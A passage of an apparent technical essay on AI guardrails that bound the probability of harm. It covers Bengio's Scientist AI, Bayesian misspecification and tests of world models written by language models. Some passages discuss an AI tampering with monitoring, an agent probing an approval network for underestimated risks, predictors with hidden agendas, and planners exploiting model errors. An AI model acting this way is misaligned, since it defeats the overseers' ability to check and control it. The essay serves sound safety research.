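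The serious problem comes from theories that match the truth on all observations so far and differ only about an untried action. An example is "the true theory, except that switching off this plant destroys the grid". Existing data fit both theories equally well, so the false theory's posterior stays below the truth's by a fixed factor that depends only on how many bits the exception adds. With $\alpha$ at $8 \times 10^{-33}$, a theory whose exception adds up to about 106 bits stays in the set. If such a theory makes harm certain, the risk bound is 1.

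Trying the action once without harm would refute this theory, but not a similar one in which the disaster happens next year. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that some simple theories may fit a dataset of any size and still treat harmless actions as harmful. One remedy they suggest is a mentor who shows the AI safe behaviour, an idea from earlier work by Cohen and Marcus Hutter. Demonstrations would help with actions the mentor can safely perform, but a certifying AI is most needed for actions that nobody has performed.

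Designers can choose a larger $\alpha$ and accept a narrower guarantee. With $\alpha$ at one in a million and $\delta$ at 1%, the guarantee covers the true theory if its prior is above 1 in 10,000, which under this scheme means a description of at most 13 bits. Designers can't check whether they have set $\alpha$ low enough, because this depends on the prior of the true theory, which they haven't identified.

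### The exploding bandit experiment

Bengio and colleagues tested the bounds on a toy bandit problem small enough for exact calculation. In a bandit problem, an agent repeatedly chooses between several arms with uncertain payouts. This one had 10 arms and lasted up to 25 steps. The agent knew which of 10 features each arm had or lacked, but a hidden list of 10 zeros and ones determined which features paid. An arm's average reward was the number of its features that paid, and each reward varied randomly around that average.

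The bandit exploded, ending the episode, whenever a reward exceeded a threshold. The researchers set this threshold at about the best arm's expected reward, so the most profitable arms were also the most dangerous. They meant this to resemble a company whose profits conflict with safety.

There were 1,024 possible hidden lists, and each one served as a theory with an equal prior. The agent picked arms at random but favoured those with a higher expected reward. Before each choice, a guardrail blocked any arm whose estimated probability of explosion was above a limit $C$, and the episode ended if it blocked all of them. The experiment compared four guardrails over 10,000 episodes:

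- One used the posterior average.
- One used the recipe for independent data, although the data weren't independent.
- One used the highest harm probability among the theories kept at a cutoff $\alpha$.
- A "cheating" guardrail used the true probability, as a standard of comparison.

Despite its perfect knowledge, the cheating guardrail had many deaths when the limit $C$ was 0.1, though almost none when $C$ was small. If every action carries a 10% risk, the chance of an explosion within 25 steps is about 93%. A certifying AI that checks actions one at a time therefore also needs a limit on the total risk.

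The posterior average also avoided deaths when $C$ was small. At higher values of $C$ it allowed frequent deaths, and it generally earned less reward than the cheating guardrail. Results for the cautious set depended heavily on $\alpha$. With $\alpha$ close to 0, the guardrail blocked almost everything, so deaths and reward were both low. With $\alpha$ close to 1, it blocked very little and deaths were frequent. Reward rose with this extra risk up to a point, but at $C = 0.1$ and high $\alpha$ it began to fall because so many episodes ended early. At intermediate values of $\alpha$, the cautious set did about as well as the posterior average, sometimes worse on both reward and deaths and sometimes better on both. The recipe for independent data was about as restrictive as the cautious set with a very low $\alpha$.

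A separate test measured how often the cautious estimate was at least as high as the true probability. With 1,024 equal priors, the theory guarantees a frequency of at least $1 - 1{,}024\alpha$, which is below zero for any $\alpha$ above about 1 in 1,000. The actual frequency was much higher than this bound when $\alpha$ was large. But for arms with a true explosion probability of 50%, a large $\alpha$ usually gave an estimate that was too low. The good overall frequency came from the safer arms, where an error matters less. A certifying AI could likewise have a good average record and still fail on the few actions that matter most.

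The experiment favoured the method in two ways. The true list was always among the 1,024 candidates, and every harmless reward carried information about which arms were dangerous. An AI facing an unprecedented catastrophe may have neither advantage. The results confirm that the bound can work as a guardrail on a small problem, and that its usefulness depends on a cutoff that the theory gives little practical guidance on choosing.

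### Averaging or taking the most cautious theory

The cautious rule can be less strict than averaging. In the gas plant example, suppose the limit is 1 in 500. The posterior average is 0.005, or 1 in 200, so averaging blocks the action. With $\alpha$ at 0.05, the cautious set leaves out the relay theory, so the cautious rule gives 1 in 1,000 and allows the action. The results differ because averaging weights each theory by its plausibility, while the cautious rule counts a theory either fully or not at all.

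The average includes the true theory's harm probability multiplied by its posterior, so it can be too low by at most a factor of 1 divided by that posterior. If the relay theory is true, with its posterior of 1%, the average is at most a hundred times too low. This bound is reassuring when the true theory has a substantial posterior, but it weakens as the posterior shrinks and is nearly worthless at one in a billion.

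Averaging handles far-fetched exceptions much better than the cautious bound does. A theory that adds a 20-bit exception to the truth and makes disaster certain contributes only about one in a million to the average, but it raises the cautious bound to 1 if it stays in the set. Averaging can also rank options when each is catastrophic under some theory. For the gas plant, switching it off and leaving it on might both get a cautious bound of 1, so the bound would not help operators choose between them.

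Averaging is only as reliable as the weights. To report a probability below one in a million, the certifying AI must give a combined posterior of less than about one in a million to all theories under which disaster is nearly certain. Bishop and colleagues found the same limit for the expert with 99% confidence, whose bound couldn't fall below the remaining 1%. When data can't distinguish the dangerous theories from the safe ones, the prior determines their relative weight, and a small change in how designers encode theories could change the result by a large factor.

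Averaging seems the better rule for frequent decisions with moderate harm, since errors in both directions can even out and the record of past outcomes can expose bad weights. For irreversible harm, there is a good case for also checking the most dangerous theory that a reasonable expert would still defend. That check has the mathematical guarantee only if $\alpha$ is low enough, but it would show when a low average risk depends on giving one dangerous theory little weight.

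### Unsolved problems

Defining harm is difficult even when the list of candidates includes the true theory. Suppose one theory predicts blackouts, and another predicts what the monitoring system will record as blackouts. As long as the monitoring works, both fit the data equally well and their relative odds don't change. If an AI tampers with the monitoring, the theory about the records fits the new data better, so the true theory loses weight just when it is needed to predict real blackouts.

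The cautious set partly solves this problem. With a small enough $\alpha$, it very probably contains both theories until the monitoring first fails. The guardrail can then block the first attempt at tampering if tampering counts as harm under the true theory, which requires someone to have built that judgement into the definition of harm. Bengio and colleagues hope that an AI could learn to interpret instructions in ordinary language and retain several interpretations when the wording is ambiguous.

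Other open problems concern computation. Nobody can list every theory of a national grid, so a neural network would have to approximate the posterior, and a fast search would have to find the most cautious plausible theory each time an action comes up. Full theories may also be too large to handle. Bengio and colleagues suggest deriving bounds from partial explanations, much as people tell cautious stories about what could go wrong before a risky decision. This would also relax the requirement that one theory be correct about everything, but they haven't yet derived such bounds.

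Bengio points out in *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail* that more computing power should bring such approximations closer to the true posterior, so safety could improve as AI grows more powerful. The general bound also doesn't need unlimited data. But computing power helps only with the calculation, and can't provide evidence to distinguish two theories with the same predictive record or raise the prior probability of the true theory.

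The guarantee covers every action, but only when the calculation is exact. When the network approximates it, an agent that proposes many actions and learns which ones get approval may find those whose risk the network underestimates. Mistakes that are rare across all possible actions can then become common among the ones the agent proposes.

### The Scientist AI proposal

Bengio and colleagues want such guardrails for a larger plan, which they describe in their 2025 paper on superintelligent agents. The plan centers on a "Scientist AI", a system that explains and predicts the world without pursuing goals in it. It combines a world model, which generates theories to explain the data, with an inference machine, which answers questions with probabilities.

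For those answers, the proposal relies mainly on averaging. The inference machine approximates the average of all theories' predictions, weighted by their posterior probabilities. Bengio and colleagues argue that this avoids a common fault of ordinary training, which can learn just one of several explanations that fit the data equally well. If only one of two such explanations implies that an action is harmful, an ordinary network may learn the other and predict no harm, while the average still reflects the risk.

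The guardrail would block an action when the estimated probability of harm crosses a threshold. Bengio and colleagues also want it to warn when harm is plausible under any reasonable interpretation of the safety goals, so the plan partly follows the more cautious rule. They don't specify a cutoff for "plausible", and the choice of cutoff mattered most in the bandit experiment.

Bengio and colleagues also use the prior to address the concern that a theory could fit the data but contain a hidden agenda. Describing an agent with goals takes extra bits, and just 10 extra bits make a theory 1,024 times less probable. The agenda may also make the theory's predictions worse. This reduces the influence of such theories in an averaging system, but does little for a cautious set with an $\alpha$ near $10^{-32}$, which keeps theories with far larger penalties. They say this threat needs more research,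 and that their methods for approximating the posterior have so far worked only on short theories in specific fields.

Bengio founded the nonprofit LawZero in June 2025 to build Scientist AI. According to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, published in November 2026, LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027. Scientist AI will first act as a guardrail for other AI systems, such as Claude and Gemini.

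The group's main theoretical advance in 2026 concerns whether such a system would report its probabilities honestly. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) announced a formal argument that, under stated conditions, training is very unlikely to produce a predictor with dangerous goals of its own. The training data would distinguish "someone claimed X" from "X is true", and training would never reward the predictor for the effects of its answers on the world. To cause serious harm, the predictor would have to give coordinated false answers across many questions, and nothing in the training would push it to do that.

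This addresses a gap in the earlier work, where the bound was only as trustworthy as the network that estimated it. But LawZero says the argument doesn't cover deliberate misuse, isolated honest mistakes, or larger agents built around the predictor. A risk bound that is too low because the data contained no evidence of a danger would be an honest mistake. The formal argument also still requires at least one candidate to be a correct causal model. The stated defence is that theories can be written in ordinary language, mathematics or computer code of any length, so every known scientific model can be expressed. That makes the list of candidates very broad, but a true theory with a long description would then start with a prior far below $2^{-100}$.

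## What happens to the bound when no candidate model is true

Any list of grid models is misspecified, so the guarantees of Bengio and colleagues don't strictly apply to a real grid. A certifying AI can still run the calculation on a list of false models. Its posterior will usually become as concentrated as it would if the list included a true model, and the resulting number will look the same as a valid bound.

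### Where the posterior settles

Which false model the data favour depends on the KL divergence. For a true distribution $P$ and a candidate $Q$, the divergence $D(P\|Q)$ is the average, under $P$, of the logarithm of $P$'s probability for an observation divided by $Q$'s. When we compare two candidates $A$ and $B$, the terms for $P$ cancel. After $n$ independent observations, the data have shifted the log odds towards $A$ by about

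$$n\,[\,D(P\|B) - D(P\|A)\,].$$

The candidate with the smaller divergence gains on its rival at a steady average rate, even though both are false.

Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, showed that under certain conditions the posterior ends up confined to a particular set of candidates. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics*, proved that the posterior concentrates near the candidate closest to the truth in KL divergence, and worked out how fast. Their theorem requires that the prior put enough weight near that candidate, that the family of models not be too complex, and that some technical conditions hold. These requirements go beyond what a correct model needs, and Ramamoorthi, Sriram and Martin (2013), in *On Posterior Concentration in Misspecified Models*, give examples showing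 that some such extra assumptions are necessary.

Berk also found that the set may contain several candidates, in which case the posterior need not converge. In a coin example from Grünwald and van Ommen (2014), *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, one candidate gives heads a probability of 20%, the other gives 80%, and the coin is fair, so both are equally wrong. After 10,000 flips, the numbers of heads and tails typically differ by about 100. Each surplus head or tail multiplies the odds by 4, so the posterior favours one candidate by roughly $10^{60}$ to 1, and later flips can reverse the result. If heads were the harm, a certifying AI could report a risk of 20% with near-total confidence when the true risk was 50%.

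Bengio and colleagues remark that their consistency result for independent data can survive misspecification if the closest candidates take the place of the truth. The argument for the harm bound then goes through as well, with the same substitution. If $\tau^\circ$ is the single closest candidate, then with enough data

$$P(H \mid x, \tau^\circ, D) \le P(H \mid x, \tilde\tau, D).$$

The certifying AI reports the right-hand side of the inequality. This number is at least as high as the harm probability under the closest candidate, but the inequality no longer includes the true harm probability.

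The result for dependent data fails at an earlier step. Its proof relied on a multiplier that averages 1 when a candidate's own probabilities are correct. In the earlier coin example, the candidate gave heads 50% and the posterior average gave 70%. If the coin really lands heads 60% of the time, the multiplier averages $0.6 \times 1.4 + 0.4 \times 0.6 = 1.08$. Ville's inequality then doesn't apply, and a candidate's posterior can sink below any chosen floor.

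### A normal model of a heavy-tailed quantity

Suppose a certifying AI monitors a quantity on the grid, and harm occurs when that quantity exceeds 10. Its true distribution is a Student t distribution with 3 degrees of freedom, which is bell-shaped like a normal distribution but produces extreme values far more often. The AI's candidate models are all normal distributions.

*On the Brittleness of Bayesian Inference* (Owhadi, Scovel and Sullivan, 2013) shows that the closest normal distribution always has the same mean and variance as the true distribution, whatever that distribution's shape. Here the mean is 0 and the variance is 3. Under this normal, the probability of a value above 10 is about $4 \times 10^{-9}$. The true probability is about $1.1 \times 10^{-3}$, roughly 270,000 times higher.

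Kleijn and van der Vaart's theorem doesn't cover this case, because the tails of the t distribution violate one of its technical conditions. But we can check the result directly, because the likelihood of a normal depends on the data only through their mean and variance, which approach 0 and 3 as the sample grows. Berk (1970), in *Consistency a Posteriori*, likewise found that exponential models, which include the normals, behave well under mild conditions even when they are wrong.

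Using the most cautious plausible normal doesn't rescue the bound. Suppose the AI fixes the mean at 0, gives a range of variances equal priors, and keeps every normal whose posterior is at least a millionth of the leader's. This keeps at least as many candidates as the rule of Bengio and colleagues would with $\alpha$ at one in a million. If the variance of the sample is 3, the results are as follows:

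| Observations | Largest variance kept | Risk bound | How far below the true risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 7.0 | 8 in 100,000 | about 14 times |
| 1,000 | 3.8 | 1.7 in 10 million | about 6,000 times |
| 10,000 | 3.2 | 1.3 in 100 million | about 80,000 times |
| no limit | 3.0 | 4 in a billion | about 270,000 times |

More data make the bound worse, because they rule out the wide normals that came closest to the true risk.

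The posterior penalizes such a large error only slightly because the KL divergence weights each error by how often the affected outcomes occur. Understating the harm 270,000-fold adds only about 0.012 nats per observation to the divergence. A value of 10 among 1,000 observations raises the estimated variance by about 0.1, and the AI continues to use a normal distribution that is slightly wider.

In this example an operator would probably notice the problem, since values above 10 occur about once in 940 observations and the closest normal predicts one in 260 million. Rarer harms are more worrying. If harm begins at 100 instead of 10, its probability is below $10^{-700}$ under the closest normal. Its true probability is about one in a million, so a record of 10,000 observations would very probably contain no harm.

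In a more extreme comparison, Owhadi and colleagues note that a normal distribution gives a deviation of at least six standard deviations a probability of about two in a billion, while some distributions with the same mean and variance give it 1 in 36, which is 14 million times higher. They concede that even a modest sample would show that such a distribution is far from normal. They worry about a quantity that looks normal in its everyday range but has fatter tails, because a reasonable amount of data may not reveal the difference.

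Learning can also discard a candidate model that estimates the risk correctly. Suppose both transformers fail together on 1 hot day in 1,000. Model A treats the failures as independent and puts the probability at one in a million. Model B has the correct 1 in 1,000, but its forecasts of electricity demand are slightly worse than model A's, by 0.01 nats per day. Model A's error about joint failures worsens its forecasts by only 0.006 nats per hot day, so it predicts the data better overall. After about 1,700 hot days, the data favour model A by 1,000 to 1 on average. Model B eventually drops out of the cautious set, along with its correct estimate of the risk, however low the designers set $\alpha$.

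### Failures of convergence and tempered posteriors

In the cases so far, the posterior concentrates on the closest candidate, or on one of several equally close ones. Grünwald and van Ommen showed in experiments that it can take a long time to concentrate on a single closest candidate, even in linear regression, which predicts an output as a weighted sum of inputs.

In their main experiment, the output depended on four inputs plus random noise. For about half the data points, chosen by coin flips, the inputs and output were all zero. The candidates were linear models with up to 50 inputs, all of which wrongly assumed the same amount of noise everywhere. The best of them used only the four relevant inputs. Yet the posterior favoured models with far too many inputs, whose predictions were poor and less accurate than the models implied. Over the first 100 observations, the squared error was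 about three times that of the best candidate. When the noise assumption was correct, the same method performed very well.

The posterior recovered with enough data, but it took longer with 100 possible inputs than with 50. Grünwald and van Ommen suspect that with infinitely many it would never recover. They didn't prove this for regression, although Grünwald and John Langford had proved a similar result for a more artificial classification problem.

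The failure to converge arises because a mixture of bad candidates can predict the data better than the best single candidate, as measured by the logarithmic score that Bayes' rule uses to weight candidates. It can't arise if the family already contains every mixture of its members. Grünwald and van Ommen call their set-up "evilly chosen" and say that whether real data behave this way needs further study. They show that convergence can't be assumed, but they don't estimate how often it fails.

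Their remedy is to temper the posterior by raising the likelihood to a power $\eta$ between 0 and 1:

$$\text{posterior} \propto \text{prior} \times \text{likelihood}^{\eta}.$$

Setting $\eta$ to 1 gives ordinary Bayesian learning, and setting it to 0 ignores the data. The SafeBayes algorithm tries a series of values and picks the one that would have best predicted each next observation, on average, if each prediction came from a candidate drawn at random from the posterior. In one illustration it chose about 0.4. Most versions of the algorithm did far better than ordinary Bayes when the model was wrong and nearly as well when it was right. The usual Bayesian methods for choosing $\eta$ failed.

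Tempering of this kind helps the posterior concentrate on the closest candidate, but this doesn't help when that candidate understates the risk. In the heavy-tailed example, a fixed $\eta$ of 0.4 makes 1,000 observations count as 400, so the AI reaches the same wrong answer more slowly.

Miller and Dunson (2015), in *Robust Bayesian inference via coarsening*, raise the likelihood to a power that shrinks as data accumulate. They assume that the model produced data close to the observed data, rather than exactly the observed data. In practice the power is $1/(1+n/m)$, where $n$ is the number of observations and designers choose $m$ according to how much error they expect. The data then never count as more than $m$ observations, so the posterior never becomes fully concentrated.

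Miller and Dunson illustrate this with a fair coin whose results are recorded with errors, so that the record shows 51% heads. An ordinary posterior eventually rejects fairness. With $m = 1{,}250$, which allows for errors of about two percentage points, the coarsened posterior continues to favour fairness however long the record grows. If the record shows 56% heads, the coarsened posterior correctly rejects fairness.

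For the heavy-tailed quantity, setting $m$ to 100 would keep the cautious bound near its value in the first row of the table, which is about 14 times too low. Setting $m$ to about 50 would make the bound valid, but if harm began at 100, $m$ would have to be about 7. Only someone who already knew the true tail could choose the right value, so coarsening reduces false confidence but does not guarantee a valid bound.

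### Bayesian brittleness

A model that is only slightly wrong can still give very wrong conclusions. Owhadi and colleagues proved that slightly changing a Bayesian model of continuous data can move its posterior estimate to the highest or lowest value the original model allows. They measure the size of the change by total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any event, or by a related distance. The result holds for any tolerance, however small, and any amount of data, provided the instruments record the data finely enough. The main condition is that no candidate puts substantial probability on a very small region, and most standard models of continuous data meet it.

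The proof slightly alters candidate models so that they give zero probability to tiny intervals around the observed data. *Is Bayesian inference "brittle"?* (Wallstrom and Higdon, 2013) gives a simple version in which the data are 0.15, 0.20, 0.28 and 0.40, and the task is to estimate the mean of the distribution they came from. The ordinary posterior gives 0.26, close to the true value of 0.30. If we alter every candidate with a mean below 0.99 in this way, the data rule out all the altered candidates, however small the alterations are. The posterior estimate then jumps to nearly 1, even though the remaining candidates give the data a probability of around $10^{-38}$.

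Wallstrom and Higdon object that nobody would know where to cut the notches before seeing the data, and nobody would believe in them afterwards. Evans makes a related criticism of a companion paper in *Review of "Brittleness of Bayesian inference and new Selberg formulas"*. Evans argues that real measurements have limited precision and so only finitely many possible values, and that too large a class of priors will produce extreme but uninformative results.

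Owhadi and colleagues reply that any search for the worst prior has to take the data into account. They also tested a restriction that excludes deep notches. In one example, the highest prior estimate of a probability was 0.5. When they required every candidate to give the data a probability within a factor of 2 of a reference value, the highest posterior estimate was still 0.8, and with a factor of 10 it was 0.99. They accept that inference is robust when the number of possible outcomes is finite, but say brittleness can affect fine discretizations of continuous systems. In an update also titled *On the Brittleness of Bayesian Inference*, Owhadi and Scovel (2015) add that inference is robust when the class of priors has finitely many dimensions. Brittleness appears when modellers fix only finitely many features and leave infinitely many open.

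The critics seem right that brittleness is no reason to distrust an ordinary analysis, since the notched models that produce it are implausible. Brittleness matters more when an AI is certifying a bound that is meant to hold for every model within a small total-variation distance of its own, because that bound may be vacuous.

More encouragingly, the same paper shows that the posterior eventually converges on the true distribution if designers add it to the prior with even a tiny weight. In the heavy-tailed example, the divergence between the truth and the closest normal is about 0.19 nats per observation, so a t distribution with a prior of one in a million would overtake that normal after about 70 observations on average.

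### A prior over every computable model

If one extra candidate can make such a difference, designers might try to include them all. In the 1960s, Ray Solomonoff proposed a prior that covers every computer program that generates predictions. It halves a program's weight for each additional bit of length. If the true process is computable, some program describes it and has a positive prior, so realizability holds. LawZero's plan to allow theories of any length in words, mathematics or code has a similar aim.

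The defence has mathematical support. If the shortest program for the true process has $L$ bits, the total expected error of the predictions over all time, measured in KL divergence, is at most about $L \ln 2$ nats. For 100 bits, that is 69 nats. This is a very good guarantee for everyday predictions but a weak one for rare harms. The rival theory described earlier, which understated an hourly accident risk a thousandfold, added so little expected error per hour that the predictions could repeat its mistake for about 1,300 years before the total reached 69 nats.

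No computer can calculate the universal prior exactly, because that would require knowing which programs eventually produce an output and which run forever. Every predictor that a computer can run is misspecified for some computable process. Given any such predictor, we can build a sequence of zeros and ones by always choosing the symbol to which it gives the lower probability. The sequence is computable, but the predictor never does better on it than a coin toss. If the sequence had been on the predictor's list with a positive prior, the predictor would have learned it.

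A certifying AI could face something like that sequence, because its approvals change what happens next in the world it models. Traders who profit from outguessing its forecasts, or another AI that searches for actions whose risk it underestimates, would push outcomes away from its predictions. A complete model of the world would also have to include the certifying AI's own calculations, which it can't simulate in full while also doing everything else. Even an AI with the exact universal prior would have this problem, because a world that contained an uncomputable predictor would not in general be computable, and so might not be on its list of candidate models.

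Computing time is the more immediate obstacle. There are about $10^{30}$ programs of 100 bits. A computer running a billion billion steps per second would need about 40,000 years to test them all, even if each test took only one step. And 100 bits is very short for a model of a grid. A practical system would search a small part of the space, guided by what it has already learned, and could miss the true process even if that process was on the list.

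A broad list of candidate models is still worthwhile because it makes it more likely that some candidate has roughly the right tail or the right link between failures. But the universal prior doesn't justify assuming realizability for a real certifying AI.

### When misspecification is harmless

A false model still gives a valid bound when it overstates the risk. In the heavy-tailed example, the closest normal distribution does this for moderate harms. It gives a 4.2% probability of a value above 3, while the true probability is 2.9%. But it understates the probability of a value above 4, giving 1.0% when the true probability is 1.4%.

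The closest normal distribution also has the true mean and variance, so it would be safe to use if harm depended only on those. Similarly, in regression, Kleijn and van der Vaart show that a Bayesian who wrongly assumes normal errors can still recover the true relationship between inputs and average output. Grünwald and van Ommen add that the closest linear model gives the correct value for its own average squared error, even when it is wrong about how the noise varies. Neither result covers the chance of an extreme error, which is usually what a harm bound is about.

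Errors in parts of the model that have nothing to do with harm can still matter, as the two transformer models showed. Model B lost posterior weight because its good account of failures was paired with a poor account of demand. Designers can avoid this by letting the AI combine any account of demand with any account of failures, and by giving the two parts independent priors. If the likelihood also splits into a factor for each part, an error about demand can't affect what the AI learns about failures. But this works only if demand and failures are separate in reality. A heatwave that raises demand and also overheats transformers links the two, and a model that separates them will fail to predict the days when both go wrong.

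The data must also come from conditions like those in which the AI will use the bound, because the "closest" model is the one that is closest on average over the situations observed. For example, the heat that current generates in a wire rises with the square of the current. Suppose the candidates are all straight lines, and the data cover currents spread evenly from zero to the normal maximum. The best line is typically off by about 7% of the heat generated at that maximum, which may be good enough for routine operation. But at one and a half times the maximum current, the line predicts 1.33 times the heat generated at the normal maximum, when the true figure is 2.25 times.

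## Tests of AI-built world models, and search that finds their errors

A certifying AI would need world models for many different decisions, and people could not write them all by hand. Language models might write them from descriptions in ordinary language. Two experiments in 2026 tested how well language models do this, and one also measured what happens when a planner relies on a world model with a hidden error.

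### Models that run but do not match

In *Evaluating LLM-Generated World Models for Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning*, Djaffal, Jamal and colleagues (2026) asked five language models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, to turn written scenarios into formal models. Each formal model had to specify the players, the possible states, the available actions, the probability of each outcome and what each player could observe.

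The benchmark contains 44 scenarios. Ten are toy problems for testing the scoring method. The language models worked on the other 34, which comprise nine games with known rules, 11 open-ended situations and 14 scenarios in which local customs matter. The 410 formal models they produced went through three checks:

- A mechanical audit tested whether the model ran and was consistent, for example whether its probabilities added up to 1.
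- A structural comparison measured how closely the model matched a reference. For games, the reference was a complete model that the researchers had written.
- A semantic check looked for elements that should be present and for assumptions that the scenario didn't support.

The structural score for games, called F1, combines two measures. Coverage is the share of the reference that the generated model reproduces, and precision is the share of the generated model that the reference supports. Then

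$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{coverage} \times \text{precision}}{\text{coverage} + \text{precision}},$$

which is 1 for an exact match. Differences in naming don't lower the score.

Of the 135 game models, 134 passed the mechanical audit, but only 28 matched the reference exactly, and the mean F1 was 0.366. The main error was added structure. In a game with two bid levels, Claude Opus 5 added other levels that the instructions had ruled out, and its model grew to 101 states. In the open-ended situations, four of the five language models mostly left things out instead, with coverage between 0.21 and 0.38, although most of what they included was justified.

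Omissions from a world model are the more obvious threat to a risk bound, because a missing participant or outcome can hide a harm. But additions can also make the bound too low, for example if the model includes an escape route that doesn't exist.

The score of 0.366 is not an error rate, because many situations have several reasonable formal models and the scoring penalises a model that is more detailed than the reference. On one toy problem, a sound hand-written model scored only 0.68 for this reason. A simpler scoring method, comparing inventories of features, gave the five language models averages between 0.52 and 0.82 on the games. The main comparison stopped after three moves, so it could miss later differences. Djaffal and colleagues did not test whether a planner would make worse decisions with these models.

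The semantic check was automatic, and no human reviewed its results. It passed all 135 game models, including those whose structures were very different from the reference. A certifying AI that relied on the mechanical and semantic checks would therefore have accepted nearly every model.

Language models can do much better when they have complete rules. In *World-Time Compute with Verified Code World Models* (2026), a program written from the full text of the rules passed every test in a set designed to exercise each branch of them. In the same experiment, a program that looked up the most similar of 10,000 recorded transitions reproduced all eight complete runs exactly but passed only 30% of the branch tests. Matching ordinary behaviour can therefore be a poor guide to whether a model contains the right rules.

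### A rare rule that decides skilled games

*When a Verified World Model Still Loses* (Aguilar Martín, 2026) studies a setup in which a language model writes the rules of a game as a program, and a planner uses the program to search for good moves. Developers accept the program if it correctly predicts every transition in a sample of randomly played games. The paper measures the harm from relying on this agreement.

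This test worked well for small games with complete rules. No program that passed it turned out to be wrong in the positions that the planner visited. For tic-tac-toe, a check of all 5,478 reachable positions found no error that could affect play.

Aguilar Martín then looked for a rule that matters in skilled play but rarely in random play. The game is a small relative of chess in which players try to capture the opposing general. Under an extra rule, the player with more pieces wins if both generals are still alive after 100 turns. This rule decides about 2.5% of random games but roughly half of skilled ones.

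A model without the rule can pass the test with 100% accuracy. It also matches the true game in at least 98% of the positions its planner visits. But a planner using it scored only 0.404 against an opponent using the true rules, counting a draw as half a win. When both sides used the true rules, the score was 0.495. The difference of 0.091, measured over 4,800 games, is too large to attribute to chance.

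This result came from a hand-written stand-in model, which isolates the effect of the missing rule. Models that GPT-5.4-mini wrote from the incomplete rules did worse. Nine of 20 passed the test, and those nine scored 0.345 on average, probably because they had other flaws too. In all nine cases, the sample of random games happened to contain no game that the missing rule decided.

Aguilar Martín gave two GPT-5.4 models 54 genuine examples of the rule, but neither wrote it into its program. In another test, the feedback included the correct result wherever the program was wrong, and the rule was still missing in all 12 attempts. When the written instructions included the rule, the smaller model encoded it correctly on the first attempt. Aguilar Martín acknowledges that stronger language models may be better at inferring rules. But for an unprecedented catastrophe, there may be no examples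 to learn from and nobody who can state the missing rule.

### The danger law

The chance that a test misses a rule is easy to calculate. Suppose each random game triggers the rule with probability $r$, which Aguilar Martín calls its rarity. One game fails to trigger it with probability $1-r$, so $N$ independent games all fail to do so with probability $(1-r)^N$. If a planner with the incomplete model loses $c$ per game on average, the expected loss is

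$$\text{danger} = c \times (1-r)^N.$$

The second factor is exact, while $c$ has to be measured. Changing the turn limit changes how often random games trigger the rule. With $c = 0.091$ and a test of 40 games, the law gives:

| Random games that trigger the rule | Chance that the test misses it | Expected loss per game |
|---|---|---|
| 10.7% | 1% | 0.001 |
| 5.6% | 10% | 0.009 |
| 2.5% | 36% | 0.033 |
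| 1.1% | 63% | 0.058 |
| 0.67% | 77% | 0.070 |

The danger grows as the rule becomes rarer. Rare events usually contribute little to expected loss, but this rule is rare only in random play. When Aguilar Martín raised the turn limit from 30 to 100, the share of random games that reached it fell from 44% to 7%. The share of skilled games that reached it stayed at roughly a fifth to a quarter, so the loss from not knowing the rule stayed about the same.

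### What a clean sample certifies

A test without errors does support a guarantee, which extends the $3/N$ rule to any level of confidence. Suppose the model is final before anyone draws the sample, and the test recognises every error it meets. Let $\mu$ be the probability that a game drawn in the same way runs into an error. After $N$ clean games, with confidence $1-\delta$,

$$\mu \le \frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{N}.$$

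The bound works for games of any size because it doesn't require listing the possible positions. If developers also used the sample to build the model, the bound must be much looser to account for the number of programs they might have written. In that case, for a program of 10,000 bits, the bound falls below 1 only after about 7,000 games.

The guarantee holds only for the distribution that produced the sample, because $\mu$ is a probability under that distribution. Other ways of playing can reach the same errors far more often. If players have at most $b$ options at each of $m$ moves, skilled play can be up to $b^m$ times as likely as random play to reach an error. Leduc poker, a simplified poker game, has up to three options at each of up to eight moves, so the factor is 6,561. After 8,000 random games without an error, the bound is about 0.0004 for random play but 2.5 for arbitrary play,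 which is useless because a probability can't exceed 1.

Aguilar Martín built a game called Beacon to show that this worst case can happen. Each player has a hidden type and must make eight safe moves, and an unsafe move loses at once. Players can tell which moves are safe from their own type. A player who moves at random chooses a safe move half the time, so two random players both survive in 1 game in 65,536. In the final round, each player guesses the other's type, which the earlier moves revealed.

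The faulty model in this experiment was correct except that it reversed the other player's type in the final round. It passed a test of 2,000 random games, with no errors in 8,156 checks. A planner using it then lost all 1,200 games against a planner with the correct model.

Replacing one of the 2,000 random games with an expert game, played by a planner that had the correct rules, exposed the fault. The planner reached the final round, and its game revealed four mismatches. This fixed the test, but someone would still have to correct the model.

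One game was enough because every skilled game of Beacon reaches the faulty round. If only 1 skilled game in 1,000 reached the error, testers would need about 3,000 such games for a 95% chance of finding it. The expert also needed the correct rules, which nobody has for a national grid. Engineers can still use part of this approach by testing a model on the plans a controller is likely to choose, using independent measurements where those plans are safe to try.

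### How search selects a model's errors

In the chess-like game, skilled play reached positions where the missing rule applied, whether or not the planner's model contained that rule. A planner can also choose a bad plan because an error in its model makes the plan look good. The survey *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives this as one reason why accurate prediction alone doesn't establish safety.

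Suppose a grid controller compares 10,000 plans, and the world model has a 1 in 10,000 chance of wrongly rating any one of them safe. If the errors are independent, the chance that at least one plan is wrongly rated is

$$1 - (1 - 10^{-4})^{10{,}000} \approx 63\%.$$

With 30,000 plans, it is 95%.

The chance that the controller picks such a plan depends on whether the error is related to how good the plan looks. If it is unrelated, the chosen plan has only a 1 in 10,000 chance of being wrongly rated, however many plans the controller compares. If wrongly rated plans always look best, the chance is the full 63%.

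There is good reason to expect some connection, because precautions cost money and a plan that omits a necessary one tends to look cheap. For example, a controller might save money by loading both transformers heavily on a hot afternoon and keeping no reserve. If the world model treats their failures as independent, it will rate this plan safe. But similar plans tend to share the same errors, so 10,000 variations on one schedule may offer far fewer than 10,000 independent chances of a mistake.

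*A Plan or an Adversarial Example?* (Tian, Wen and Li, 2026) reports this kind of selection in simulated robotics tasks. In one task, an agent had to move through a door between two rooms. The planner sampled 300 sequences of actions, kept the 30 with the best predicted results, sampled new sequences similar to those, and repeated the process.

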